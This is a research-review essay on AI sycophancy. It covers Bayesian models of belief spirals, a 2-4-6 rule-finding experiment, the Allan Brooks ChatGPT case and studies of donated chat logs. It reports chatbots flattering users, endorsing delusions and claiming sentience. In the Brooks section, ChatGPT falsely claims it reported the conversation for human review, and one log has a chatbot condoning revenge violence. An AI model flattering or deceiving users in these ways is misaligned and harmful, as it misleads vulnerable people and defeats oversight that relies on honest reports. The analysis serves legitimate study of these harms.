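The second model comes from *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026). A user sees some initial evidence, forms beliefs about several hypotheses, and tells the chatbot one of them, chosen with probability proportional to how strongly the user believes it. The chatbot then produces an example of what the world would look like if that hypothesis were true. The user mistakes the example for independent evidence and updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

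The main result is that this exchange leaves the average belief where it was. Let P(h) be the user's belief in a hypothesis h before the example. The chance that the chatbot produces a particular example d depends only on what the user might have said:

P(d) = sum over all hypotheses h\* of P(d | h\*) · P(h\*)

Bayes' rule has the same quantity as its denominator:

new belief in h = P(d | h) · P(h) ÷ P(d)

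The average new belief is each possible result multiplied by how often it occurs, P(d), and summed over all examples. P(d) cancels, leaving P(h) times the sum of P(d | h) over all examples. That sum is 1, so the average new belief is P(h), the user's starting belief. The true state of the world doesn't appear in the calculation, so the exchange can't bring users closer to it on average.

With an honest source, the probability of each example depends on the truth instead, so nothing cancels. As examples accumulate, the user comes to favour the hypothesis that best predicts them. If one hypothesis is exactly right, the user's belief in it approaches 100%.

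The nurse's reviews show the difference. Suppose she is 60% sure that the hospital is a bad employer, although it is a good one. The next review has these average effects:

| How the chatbot produces the review | Chance that it is bad | Her average belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Honestly, from the real hospital | 40% | 57.7% |
| From her stated guess, as in Batista and Griffiths | 52% | 60.0% |
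| Always confirming her guess, as in Chandra and colleagues | 60% | 61.5% |

Each user's belief changes even though the average stays the same. A bad review raises her belief that the hospital is bad from 60% to 69%, a good one lowers it to 50%, and later reviews move it further in one direction or the other. If 100 users start at 60% and continue long enough, about 60 will end up nearly certain that the hospital is bad and about 40 nearly certain that it is good. This split would be the same at any hospital, so the users as a group have learned nothing about this one.

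The sequence of reviews would also look normal to her. The chatbot generates each review with exactly the probability her own beliefs give it, so she couldn't discover the problem by studying the reviews alone. The evidence is in how the reviews relate to what she said just before, which the informed user in the other model learns to check.

The average depends on how people choose what to say. If the nurse always stated her most likely hypothesis instead of sometimes voicing the less likely one, the chatbot would draw more examples from that hypothesis, and her average belief in it would rise to 61.5%. Many people probably state their best guess, so the result is closer to a lower limit on the distortion than to a prediction of its size.

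### Guessing the rule behind 2-4-6

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. A hidden rule determines which sets of three numbers are allowed, and 2-4-6 is given as an example. In the original puzzle, the rule is that the numbers increase. People tend to guess something narrower, such as even numbers that increase by two, and then propose sets like 8-10-12 that fit their guess. These sets also fit the true rule, so people hear "yes" each time and grow confident in the wrong guess.

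A Bayesian can make the same mistake very quickly. Suppose the numbers go up to 100. There are 125,000 ways to choose three even numbers in order, with repeats allowed, but only 48 of them increase by two each time. Someone who thinks 8-10-12 is a random example of the rule should conclude that it is about 2,600 times more likely under the narrow rule than under "any three even numbers". If a chatbot picked 8-10-12 to match the person's guess, the example is hardly evidence for the narrow rule. A single example such as 2-8-14 would have refuted that rule.

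In the experiment, the hidden rule was that all three numbers must be even. The researchers recruited 557 people online and had each of them talk to GPT-5.1-Chat for three rounds. The first round started with 2-4-6, and the AI supplied a new sequence in each of the other two. In every round, participants wrote down their hypothesis and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. The instructions given to the AI differed between groups:

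| Condition | How the AI chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule confirming | To fit both the participant's guess and the true rule | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default GPT | No instructions on choosing sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Rule disconfirming | To contradict the guess but fit the true rule | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random sequence | From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

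People who used the unmodified chatbot found the rule only a fifth as often as those who saw random sequences, yet they became slightly more confident. Their results were close to those of people whose AI was explicitly told to confirm their guess. A language model marked the answers, and only "even numbers" or an equivalent counted as correct.

Some of these comparisons are stronger than others. The difference in discovery between confirming and disconfirming sequences wasn't statistically significant, and the difference between default and disconfirming was barely significant on a one-sided test. Batista and Griffiths report that the default and confirming conditions were statistically equivalent in discovery, but their test allowed a difference of up to 11.9 percentage points, twice the default group's discovery rate. The difference between the default chatbot and random sequences was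 large on both measures. More people in the random group left without giving a final rating (16.1%, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group), but even if all of them had kept their initial confidence, the random group's average confidence would still have fallen by about 48 points.

Most people who saw random sequences still didn't find the rule. They mainly learned that their first guess was wrong. This is progress, and their lower confidence was justified. But an AI that only reduces false confidence may leave many users without an answer.

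It is less clear that the default chatbot did harm by agreeing with people. If it had ignored their guesses and shown everyone 8-10-12 and then 20-22-24, the obvious sequences to follow 2-4-6, most participants would still have become more confident in a rule about increasing by two. The random sequences not only ignored the guess but also covered a much wider range of numbers than the chatbot's. A fairer test would show some participants the sequences that the chatbot had produced for somebody else. If their confidence rose just as much, the narrow choice of examples would explain the result, rather than the chatbot's response to each person.

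The choice of examples seems to have mattered more than the tone. The researchers told a fifth version of the chatbot to validate participants enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent, without telling it how to choose sequences. In that group, 11.8% found the rule, which is more than with the default chatbot. With about 100 people in each group, though, the difference could easily be due to chance.

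The experiment also removed a defence that people have in the original puzzle. In that version, the solver proposes the sets and hears only whether each one fits, as the instructions in *Failing to Falsify* (2026) explain. A cautious solver can try 3-5-7 and learn something from a "no". Participants in this experiment could only state a guess and wait for the AI to choose an example. In an ordinary chat, the nurse can ask for the best reviews of the hospital after reading the worst ones. Neither model includes this kind of steering.

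### How ideal is the ideal user?

Chandra and colleagues' title refers to "ideal Bayesians", but the naive user in their model is ideal only in that she applies Bayes' rule correctly. She remains certain that the bot is impartial however often it agrees with her, and this wrong assumption leads her to a wrong conclusion. The nurse who reads 12 flattering selections as 12 random reviews makes the same mistake as someone who counts 12 copies of one newspaper as 12 separate sources.

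The same problem arises in real conversations. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), which studies how models revise their answers, points out that Bayes' rule determines how far a belief should move only if one knows how informative the source is, and in ordinary conversation one usually doesn't. The informed user comes closer to the ideal because she is at least unsure about the source. But she still knows exactly how the bot samples its data, when it flatters, and how flattery affects its replies. No real user knows these things about a commercial chatbot.

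The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* reports that Chandra and colleagues see their user as an upper bound on human robustness. They argue that if a perfect reasoner can spiral, ordinary people should be expected to do worse. This doesn't follow for the naive user, because responding less to a misleading source is an advantage. A stubborn person who gave every report half its proper weight would need a surplus of 23 bad reviews to become 99% sure, compared with 12 for the perfect reasoner, and one who ignored chatbots would never spiral. The model does show that good reasoning isn't enough to protect someone, and that a person who spirals hasn't necessarily reasoned badly.

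Knowing about flattery in general may also help real people less than it helps the informed user. PPC Land mentions that Allan Brooks and Eugene Torres, two real users who spiralled, both came to suspect their chatbots of flattery and carried on anyway.

It is also unclear what sycophancy rate would describe a real chatbot. Chandra and colleagues take a rough range of 50% to 70% from SycEval, a benchmark that tests whether a model gives in when a user objects to its answer. In the simulation, the rate is instead how often a bot picks the most flattering piece of evidence it can. SycEval's overall rate also counts changes from a wrong answer to a right one. Batista and Griffiths cite that rate as 58.2%, with changes from right to wrong in only 14.7% of cases.

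The benchmark's results also depend on its wording. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) found that some of the benchmark's objections name a preferred answer and others don't. In tests on small open-weight models, naming an answer made models go along with the user 14 to 50 percentage points more often. A rate measured with this benchmark therefore can't be plugged into the simulation's curve to predict how many people will spiral.

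Both models also fix the possible answers in advance. The nurse can move between "good employer" and "bad employer", but she can't come to think that one ward is badly run and the rest are fine. If the truth isn't among her hypotheses, even honest evidence can only lead her to the closest one. The models can't represent a chatbot's suggestion that her real question was how far from her father she was willing to live. A new hypothesis from the AI could free someone from a false belief or lead them to one they would never have thought of alone.

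### What outside evidence would do

In both models, the chatbot is the user's only source of information. If the nurse is already nearly certain that the hospital is bad, and the inventing bot flatters her on every turn, each reply adds one bad review. An honest review from elsewhere is good 60% of the time, so five of them contain, on average, one more good review than bad. She would need more than five honest reviews for every reply to begin to recover, but two would be enough against the truthful flatterer.

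Stronger evidence changes her belief much more. A document that is 100 times as likely to exist at a good employer as at a bad one, such as an independent audit of working conditions, would take her from 99% back to about 50% at once. This assumes that she hasn't begun to distrust everything outside the chat, a possibility that neither model includes.

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, turned the same idea into a model in which belief changes continuously. Let H be the logarithm of the user's odds in favour of the false belief, so that zero means complete doubt. In its simplest form, without any initial bias or random noise, the belief changes at the rate

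dH/dt = a·H − sinh H − E

Here, *a* is the strength of the loop, which combines how much the bot echoes the user with how much the user likes being flattered. The term sinh *H* pulls the belief back towards doubt, and *E* is the influence of genuine evidence. If *a* is below 1, the belief returns to doubt when there is no evidence either way. If *a* is above 1, the belief settles at one extreme or the other.

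Genuine evidence can then dislodge a false belief only if it is strong enough. The equation gives a minimum strength of 0.33 when a is 1.5, 0.90 when a is 2, and 2.46 when a is 3. Doubling the strength of the loop from 1.5 to 3 makes the required evidence more than seven times as strong. Weaker evidence lowers the user's confidence a little but does not overturn the false belief. Once strong enough evidence has moved the user past uncertainty to the true belief, the user keeps it even if the evidence stops, because the loop now supports it.

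The truthful flatterer is harder to deal with in this model if the evidence comes through the bot itself. The bot chooses real sources that suit the user's current belief, so the evidence strengthens the loop, and a user who gives more weight to citations finds it harder to escape. Ghosh and colleagues suggest checking whether the sources are authentic, which would expose invented sources but not real ones chosen to please. The nurse would learn more by looking for the reviews that the chatbot left out.

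Comparing notes with other people can help for the same reason. *Change My View?* (2026), on persuasion in online debates, cites a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. If two Bayesians see the same complete, endless stream of evidence and neither has ruled anything out in advance, their predictions eventually agree. A flattering chatbot breaks the first condition by showing each user a different selection of the evidence. If the nurse and a colleague with the opposite opinion exchanged their chats, each would see reviews that their own chatbot had left out.

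Beaumaster and Schrater simulated a remedy that works within the chat. Their program detects signs that a simulated user's belief is hardening and, if the user resists a nudge towards doubt, returns the belief to an earlier, less certain state. This reduced the rate of spirals from 53.6% to 9.0%. But the program edits the simulated user's belief directly, which no software can do to a person. It also can't distinguish true beliefs from false ones, so it would interrupt someone who was becoming confident for good reasons.

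Real chatbots may already supply some of the missing evidence. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make choices in ten of thirty standard tasks from economics and related fields, such as investing money or giving to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to a chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. But people who talked to it moved away from their leanings on average, which brought those who had started on opposite sides 0.22 standard deviations closer together. They also became more accurate in tasks with a correct answer.

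When the researchers told the chatbot to be more sycophantic, this effect shrank, but people still didn't end up significantly more divided than those who had decided alone. Flattery pushed people in the direction the models predict, but the chatbot's useful information usually outweighed it. Its replies included some of the arguments against a person's view, whereas the simulated bots report only one item at a time. Each conversation concerned a single, fairly ordinary decision, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when someone returns to the same belief for a hundred rounds.

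## The Allan Brooks transcript: three weeks on a mathematical theory

For about three weeks in May 2025, Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Ontario who had never finished high school, kept returning to the belief that he and ChatGPT had invented a kind of mathematics that could break the world's encryption. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman told his story in the New York Times that August, working from the chat transcript. Its dated messages show who introduced each idea and how the other responded.

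Published figures for the length of the episode vary. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) dates the first question to 6 May and the collapse of the belief to 24 May, 19 days in all. In Brooks's later lawsuit against OpenAI, his lawyers' *Amended Complaint* (Tech Justice Law Project, 2025) gives a total of over 300 hours in 21 days, though it also refers to four weeks. That total would mean at least 14 hours a day while Brooks still had a job. Both accounts elsewhere give a figure of more than ten hours a day, so the total may include time when the chat was open but not in use. Futurism gives the length as 3,000 pages, and *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports more than a million words. The 90,000 words mentioned in *Man convinced of genius by chatbot* (FlowingData, 2025) may be Brooks's share, in which case ChatGPT wrote about ten words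 for each of his.

### A question about pi

On 6 May, after watching a video about pi with his eight-year-old son, Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain pi in simple terms. The answer was correct and unremarkable. He then wondered whether nature contains any perfect circles, and said the mathematics looked to him like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world. ChatGPT called this incredibly insightful and told him he was close to one of the deepest tensions between mathematics and physical reality.

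He made the remark, but ChatGPT judged it important, and his next messages depended on that judgement. Like the nurse, he had a new interpretive frame. He stopped asking what pi was and began proposing theories, including one in which numbers change over time and gain new properties. Only 36 messages after his first question, ChatGPT told him that some of the most advanced thinkers were just beginning to approach what he had said. ChatGPT could have replied more plainly that mathematicians already describe change with functions of time, and don't need the numbers to change.

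When Brooks objected that he hadn't finished high school, ChatGPT answered that Leonardo da Vinci had no formal education either. It asked whether he wanted to name the theory, then came up with the name "chronoarithmics" itself. Brooks named the chatbot Lawrence, after a butler he and his friends joked about hiring. He wrote about "our temporal math theory", and ChatGPT wrote about what would follow "if we're right".

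### From a theory to an emergency

Over the next ten days, each step took the previous one for granted.

| Date | What Brooks brought in | What ChatGPT brought in | What later messages assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 8 May | A wish for proof | A famous puzzle to solve, and a patent | The theory works |
| 8–13 May | A question about what else it could do | Cryptography, and claims of cracked encryption keys | The discovery is dangerous |
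| 15 May | A recruiter's skill at finding people | Agencies to warn, and documents to send them | Officials know about it |
| 17 May | Worry about having exposed the theory | Probable surveillance by a security agency | He is in danger |
| 18 May | A question about whether Lawrence was self-aware | A claim to be close to sentience | The chat itself is historic |

The puzzle was the knapsack problem, in which the goal is to choose items for a bag of limited capacity so that their total value is as high as possible. In Brooks's version, the items' weights and values could change over time. This was a different problem, so doing well at it wouldn't have solved the original.

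ChatGPT guided Brooks through Python code that he didn't understand, then told him that the tests had worked. His old laptop spent hours running the code, which probably made the results feel like evidence from outside the conversation, but he could only interpret them through ChatGPT.

On 15 May Brooks sent warnings to the US National Security Agency, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and others. He also messaged cryptography experts, claiming to have broken algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. ChatGPT prepared the warnings and suggested that he call himself an independent researcher on LinkedIn. One expert replied with puzzles for him to crack, then stopped answering, and nobody else responded.

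An agency that received good evidence of broken encryption would probably want to talk to whoever sent it, so the silence was evidence against the theory. ChatGPT told Brooks that people weren't answering because the discoveries were so serious. Under that explanation, silence confirmed the theory just as a reply would have. Unlike the users in the two Bayesian models, Brooks had a source besides the chatbot, but he let the chatbot interpret it. He had also made the claim to strangers under his own name, which must have made it harder to give up.

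### More than fifty reality checks

Brooks's lawyers say that he asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and that it reassured him each time. When he asked early on whether he sounded crazy or delusional, ChatGPT replied, "Not even remotely crazy." On 13 May, he asked whether it was stuck in a role-playing loop that existed only within their conversation. It said no, arguing that he had built systems in real code, cracked 1024-bit keys and debugged the program on his own computer.

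Most of these reasons came from the conversation whose reality he was questioning. ChatGPT produced its answer by continuing a text in which it had already announced a series of successes. Saying that nobody had cracked any keys would have contradicted many pages of its own messages. Luthra found a similar weakness in tests with simulated users.

The wording of the questions made matters worse. "Do I sound crazy?" is a question about Brooks, and a friendly listener can answer it without checking any mathematics. Even when the question is about the theory, reassurance is not evidence if the system would give it whether the theory is true or false. Under Bayes' rule, each such answer multiplies the odds that the theory is true by 1, so even fifty of them leave the odds unchanged.

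ChatGPT even used Brooks's doubts to support the theory. On 19 May, Brooks wrote that his brother thought he was having some sort of mania. ChatGPT listed reasons why he wasn't delusional, including that he had constantly questioned himself. It also pointed out that his brother hadn't been there for the whole process, although that was why his brother's opinion was worth having.

Brooks noticed the flattery. He asked Lawrence whether it realised what a "hype man" it had become, and it cheerfully agreed that it had. According to Milton, this comforted Brooks for a while.

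### Asking a second model

Partway through the episode, Brooks took his theory to Gemini, Google's chatbot. It replied that if chronoarithmics were viable, he would be a modern-day Einstein, with a mind at a level almost unprecedented in human history. This conditional praise didn't endorse the theory, but it also didn't tell Brooks whether the theory was viable, which was what he had wanted to know. ChatGPT agreed with Gemini wholeheartedly.

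By 24 May, dozens of researchers had ignored Brooks's announcement of ChatGPT's latest claim, that the theory had decoded a message from space. That day he opened a new Gemini chat. He now saw that his earlier prompts had been leading, so he described the framework as a hypothetical and asked how likely it was to be wrong. Gemini replied that the chance of the discovery being real was "extremely low (approaching 0%)" and that the other AI was probably mirroring its user's excitement.

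Brooks pasted this into ChatGPT, which defended the theory. He took the defence back to Gemini, which rejected it. After about half an hour of carrying messages between the two chatbots, he no longer believed ChatGPT, and it conceded that the discoveries weren't real.

*AI-Induced Psychosis*, a page by If Anyone Builds It, treats the case as an example of how loosely a model's knowledge of right and wrong is connected to its behaviour. That may be so, but Gemini gave both the flattering answer and the sceptical one, and Brooks had started a new chat and changed the question in between. WAER (2026) also reports that he began to lose certainty when nobody responded, so the second answer might not have persuaded him a week earlier.

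Asking how likely the theory was to be wrong also leans a little towards doubt, and a model that tends to agree with users might have expressed doubt for that reason. A careful user could ask for the best case for a claim and the best case against it in separate chats, without saying whose idea it is, to check whether the model's verdict depends on the wording rather than the claim.

A new session excludes the earlier conversation only if the product doesn't carry it over. In April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory feature that drew on a user's past chats, so a new chat might have drawn on the earlier ones about chronoarithmics. Another company's model wouldn't have access to those chats, but it may have the same tendency to please users, as Gemini's first answer suggests.

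Brooks's claim also had a much better test than any chatbot's opinion. Someone else could encrypt a message, keep the key, and see whether his program recovered the text. The expert who sent him puzzles had offered a similar test.

### The apology and the false reports

After Brooks turned on ChatGPT, it apologised at length. It wrote that it had reinforced a narrative that felt airtight and had failed to break a feedback loop, and it produced documents with titles like "gaslighting log". These messages are poor evidence of manipulation by ChatGPT and OpenAI, although his lawyers present them as an acknowledgement of it. Brooks had just pasted in Gemini's explanation of what had gone wrong and was now certain that ChatGPT had deceived him, so agreeing with him now meant confessing.

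Brooks then demanded that ChatGPT report itself to OpenAI. It falsely told him that it had submitted several critical flags and that the conversation was awaiting human review as a high-severity incident. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who read the chats in full, found these claims so convincing that he asked the company whether ChatGPT had gained the ability to report conversations since he left. Nolan reports that OpenAI confirmed it hadn't.

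Brooks also wrote to OpenAI himself. According to Adler, the company's support staff mostly sent generic replies, including advice on personalisation settings. But one staff member wrote that the case went beyond ordinary errors and revealed a critical failure in OpenAI's safeguards.

In his October 2025 analysis, Adler also ran *classifiers*, programs that sort text into categories, on one of Brooks's conversations with more than 200 messages. Futurism reports that OpenAI had developed the classifiers with MIT and made them open source. They flagged 86% of ChatGPT's messages for unwavering agreement and 91% for telling Brooks he was special.

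The first figure doesn't show how often the agreement was mistaken, and an ordinary chat about a recipe might also contain a lot of agreement. The second figure is harder to excuse, because few tasks call for repeatedly telling users that they are unique. Both figures come from a single conversation, which may not be typical of the whole transcript.

Adler concludes that OpenAI had tools that could have detected the problem but hadn't connected them to its other safety measures. Milton goes further and writes that the company had everything it needed to prevent the spiral. Whether Milton is right depends on what OpenAI would have done with an alert and how many harmless conversations the tools would have flagged. Adler's proposals include better-staffed support teams and prompts that encourage users to end long chats and start new ones.

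### The lawsuit

Brooks sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 6 November 2025, in one of seven cases that Tech Justice Law Project and another legal group filed that day. He wants damages, warning labels and an independent monitor. OpenAI called the situation "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Ontario recruiter sues OpenAI*. It had already told Fortune that the chats involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.

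A filing of 3 February 2026 in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, San Francisco, 2026) lists Brooks's suit as part of a coordinated proceeding. As of March, OpenAI had not filed a defence. The complaint quotes dated messages from the transcript, but its explanation of why ChatGPT behaved as it did is the plaintiff's argument.

### One case, known because it went badly

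Brooks's story reached a newspaper and a court because it was extreme. Someone who asked about pi, enjoyed the compliments and then ended the chat would have had no reason to contact a journalist. Nolan mentions an estimate of at least 17 reported spirals after long chats, including at least three with ChatGPT, but press reports aren't enough to calculate how often these spirals happen.

The transcript also can't show which cause mattered most. Brooks had trusted ChatGPT for years and had used it to work through the end of his marriage. The memory feature was new, and OpenAI had just withdrawn an update for excessive flattery. He said he had no history of mental illness, but by the middle of the month he was sleeping badly and barely eating. Four old friends who saw his screenshots at the start were also enthusiastic.

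Researchers could send Brooks's messages to other models and compare the replies, but they couldn't know how he would have answered those replies. If he had read in the first evening's reply that mathematicians already use functions of time, he might never have asked about encryption.

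## Nineteen users' chat logs: measuring influence in both directions

Psychiatrists use the term *folie à deux* for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. In *Technological folie à deux*, later published in *Nature Mental Health*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) proposed that something similar can happen between a person and a chatbot. A user voices a suspicion, and a chatbot trained on human approval confirms it, sounding like a well-informed outsider. The user becomes more convinced and writes a more suspicious message, which becomes part of the chatbot's context. The researchers expect the risk to be greatest for isolated people and those who form confident beliefs on little evidence, as people with psychosis tend to do. Two of the researchers report seeing similar patterns in patients at British clinics.

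To test the idea, they simulated 300 conversations in which GPT-4o-mini played both the user and the chatbot. The user began by saying that colleagues hadn't invited them to lunch and wondering whether this was deliberate. The researchers varied how paranoid the simulated users were and gave the chatbot one of six characters, ranging from one that encouraged paranoia to one that asked questions. Another copy of GPT-4o-mini rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. More paranoid messages from the user predicted more paranoid replies (coefficient 0.45), and more paranoid replies predicted more paranoid messages from the user (0.37). Both coefficients control for the speaker's own earlier ratings.

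The simulations show that the loop can occur when a language model plays both parts, but the 0.37 figure doesn't measure how a person would respond. A real employee might remember last week's lunch or ask a colleague. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that simulating users reveals little about how people think, and they call much of their proposal speculative.

### Cause or content

Delusions about technology are much older than chatbots. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 1919 account of a delusion about an "influencing machine" with invisible wires running to the patient's bed. Radio and television later appeared in delusions. Mehta and colleagues describe an alternative to the feedback hypothesis. It holds that technology supplies the content of a delusion without causing it. On this view, someone who would once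 have heard secret messages on the radio now finds them in ChatGPT, and would have become just as deluded if the chatbot had replied differently.

The history of radio is an imperfect guide to chatbots, because a broadcast can influence a listener like the nurse but doesn't change in response to what she believes. Even when a chatbot's reply encourages a delusion, a better reply might not have helped. Mehta and colleagues point out that contradicting a delusion is often ineffective.

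A chatbot could also make a delusion worse without starting it. Fairly mild delusional ideas are common. Mehta and colleagues note that clinically serious delusions differ from these mainly in how much they preoccupy and distress a person, and how firmly the person holds them. Someone who would have suspected a plot anyway might spend three hours a night on it instead of ten minutes because a chatbot will always discuss it. The dispute is therefore partly about whether chatbots make mild cases severe, as well as whether they create new ones.

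### The donated logs

Moore and colleagues collected chat logs from people who said that using a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Some answered a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Others came through the Human Line Project, which supports people with such experiences. Allan Brooks and others helped the researchers find participants.

The researchers kept the logs of 19 people, which contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067. One participant supplied 31% of all the messages, and another supplied only 125. Where they could identify the chatbot, it was usually GPT-4o.

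Nine of the logs contained pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light, and nine contained discussions of AI sentience. One person first asked for career advice and later planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another fell in love with a character from a screenplay they were writing with the chatbot. One participant died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

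For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (2026), Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues interviewed people about such experiences. According to Moore and colleagues, many of the interviewees had also donated logs, and their accounts matched the logs. This agreement is good evidence that the logs are genuine, but participants' accounts can't establish what would have happened with a different chatbot.

### Praise, importance and extrapolation

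After reading the logs, the researchers defined 28 codes, each for a type of message, such as one in which the chatbot claims to be sentient. They then used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, to score how well each code fitted every message, given the three messages before it. To check this labelling, the researchers coded 20 messages for each code themselves, with three people judging each message. The table compares the model's results with the majority view.

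| Type of message | Share of that party's messages | Flagged messages that the human majority confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot praises or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot ascribes grand importance to the user or their ideas | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot restates what the user said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
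| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |

The shares are averages across participants, so the person with 125 messages counts as much as the heaviest user. The finding that praise was very common looks solid, but the figure for grand importance is much less reliable. If only 4 in 13 flagged messages belonged in that category, the true share would be about 12% instead of 37.5%. Even this correction is rough, because it rests on 13 messages and the human judges often disagreed. No message in the sample got this label from all three judges.

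Moore and colleagues also noticed that chatbots often *extrapolated*, meaning they restated a user's idea, took it further, and told the user it had great implications. In one example, a user suggested that an AI's inability to feel stillness might be evidence that it isn't sentient. The chatbot offered to explore the idea further and called it a huge potential angle for AI research and philosophy. The researchers describe extrapolation as common but didn't count it. The 36.3% figure doesn't estimate it either, because their code for restating a user's message excludes replies that add substantial new content. A count would have been useful because a chatbot that extrapolates contributes something the user didn't already believe.

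The study had no comparison group of people whose chats went well, so the shares describe these 19 people's logs but don't show which behaviours set harmful conversations apart. For example, a chatbot might also praise users in most of its messages when they ask for help with a CV.

The study also found that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience, compared with the average over all the logs. Romance was much more common in some logs than in others, so part of the difference may only reflect which logs these messages came from.

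Messages with romantic content were also followed by more than twice as many messages in the same conversation as other messages at the same relative position. A message halfway through a long conversation always has more messages after it than one halfway through a short conversation, so this result means that romance occurred mostly in long conversations. Moore and colleagues recognise that romance might have kept people talking or might have developed because they talked for so long.

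The chatbot's responses to violent thoughts are alarming but hard to measure. Users expressed such thoughts in 82 messages, which two researchers checked by hand. The program classified the chatbot as encouraging violence within the next three messages in a third of these cases, and discouraging it in a sixth. However, the paper also gives 17% for encouragement in one place, and a majority of the human reviewers confirmed only 3 of the 10 messages that the program had flagged as encouraging violence. The logs do contain real examples. One user wanted to kill employees of an AI company that he believed had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and then, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her beside him.

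### How an influence builds up and fades

Mehta and colleagues analyzed 390,447 messages from 19 participants' logs, using only the label for whether a message endorsed a delusion. They counted a message if it seemed to express belief in something impossible or highly implausible, and left out jokes, fiction and figures of speech. By this measure, 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' endorsed a delusion.

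Their statistical model predicts each label from the earlier ones. It works with *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds. If a message has a 20% chance of endorsing a delusion, its odds are 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The calculation has four steps:

1. Each of the four pathways has a running total, which starts at zero in every conversation.
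2. A message that endorses a delusion adds 1 to the totals of the two pathways that start from its sender. Other messages add nothing.
3. Each time the influenced party takes a turn, the total shrinks by a fixed proportion.
4. The total, multiplied by the pathway's strength, is added to the log-odds that this party's next message will endorse a delusion.

In symbols, if z is the total, u the new impulse and λ the rate of decay, then

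new z = e^(−λ) · (old z + u)

The nurse's messages depend on the AI-to-human and human-to-self pathways:

log-odds of her message = baseline + β(AI to human) · z(AI to human) + β(human to self) · z(human to self)

The same equation describes the chatbot's messages, using the other two pathways. The researchers estimated the strengths (β) and decay rates (λ) that best fitted the logs, allowing the strengths and baselines to differ between participants. A decay rate is easier to understand as a *half-life*, the number of turns it takes for an influence to halve (0.693 ÷ λ).

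| Pathway | Strength (β) | Half-life in turns | Odds of the next message multiplied by | Total effect of one message over all later turns (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human to AI | 5.68 | 0.46 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| AI to human | 1.25 | 0.81 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| AI to self | 1.25 | 2.52 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| Human to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 2.1 | 3.0 |

The first two columns of numbers come from Mehta and colleagues, and the last two follow from their equations. The strength of 5.68 greatly overstates the users' influence, because every impulse decays once before it has any effect. With a half-life of 0.46 turns, less than a quarter of the impulse remains when the chatbot writes its next reply. The user's message still has the largest immediate effect of the four, but that effect is only about twice as large, in log-odds, as the chatbot's effect on the user.

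### A conversation in numbers

Suppose the nurse suspects that the city hospital is plotting against her, and that she and her chatbot have the average strengths and baselines. Before either has written anything delusional, her message has a 5% chance of endorsing a delusion. If she writes that there is a plot, the chance that the reply endorses a delusion rises from 7% to 21%. If the chatbot does endorse it, her next message has a 16% chance of endorsing a delusion. If it doesn't, the chance is 10%, still above the original 5% because of her own earlier message.

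The next table gives the chances when every earlier message in the conversation has endorsed the delusion.

| Exchange | Her message | The reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 21% |
| 2 | 16% | 48% |
| 3 | 29% | 67% |
| After a very long run | 72% | 95% |

The influence builds up, then levels off, because each total eventually loses as much per turn as it gains. Even after a very long run, she would have about a one in four chance of writing something that didn't endorse the delusion.

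Now suppose the user and the chatbot both endorse the delusion in the first three exchanges, and she drops the subject in her fourth message. The chatbot's next reply would still have about a 50% chance of endorsing the delusion, mostly because of the chatbot's earlier replies. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps turning after someone stops pushing it.

### When the chatbot's influence overtakes the user's

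A user's delusional message affects the chatbot more at first, but its influence fades faster. To find when the two influences are equal, set them equal after n turns:

5.68 · e^(−1.51n) = 1.25 · e^(−0.86n)

n = ln(5.68 ÷ 1.25) ÷ (1.51 − 0.86) = 1.51 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 2.3

The user's influence is still larger at the second turn (0.28 against 0.22 log-odds), and the chatbot's is larger from the third turn onwards (0.09 against 0.06 at the third turn). Both influences are small by then, since an increase of 0.09 in the log-odds raises the odds by only about 10%.

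Mehta and colleagues conclude that chatbots have a longer-lasting influence on people than people have on chatbots. The chatbots' influence does have a longer half-life, but both half-lives are shorter than one turn. Over all later turns combined, a delusional message from a user has a larger total effect on the chatbot (1.6) than one from the chatbot has on the user (0.9).

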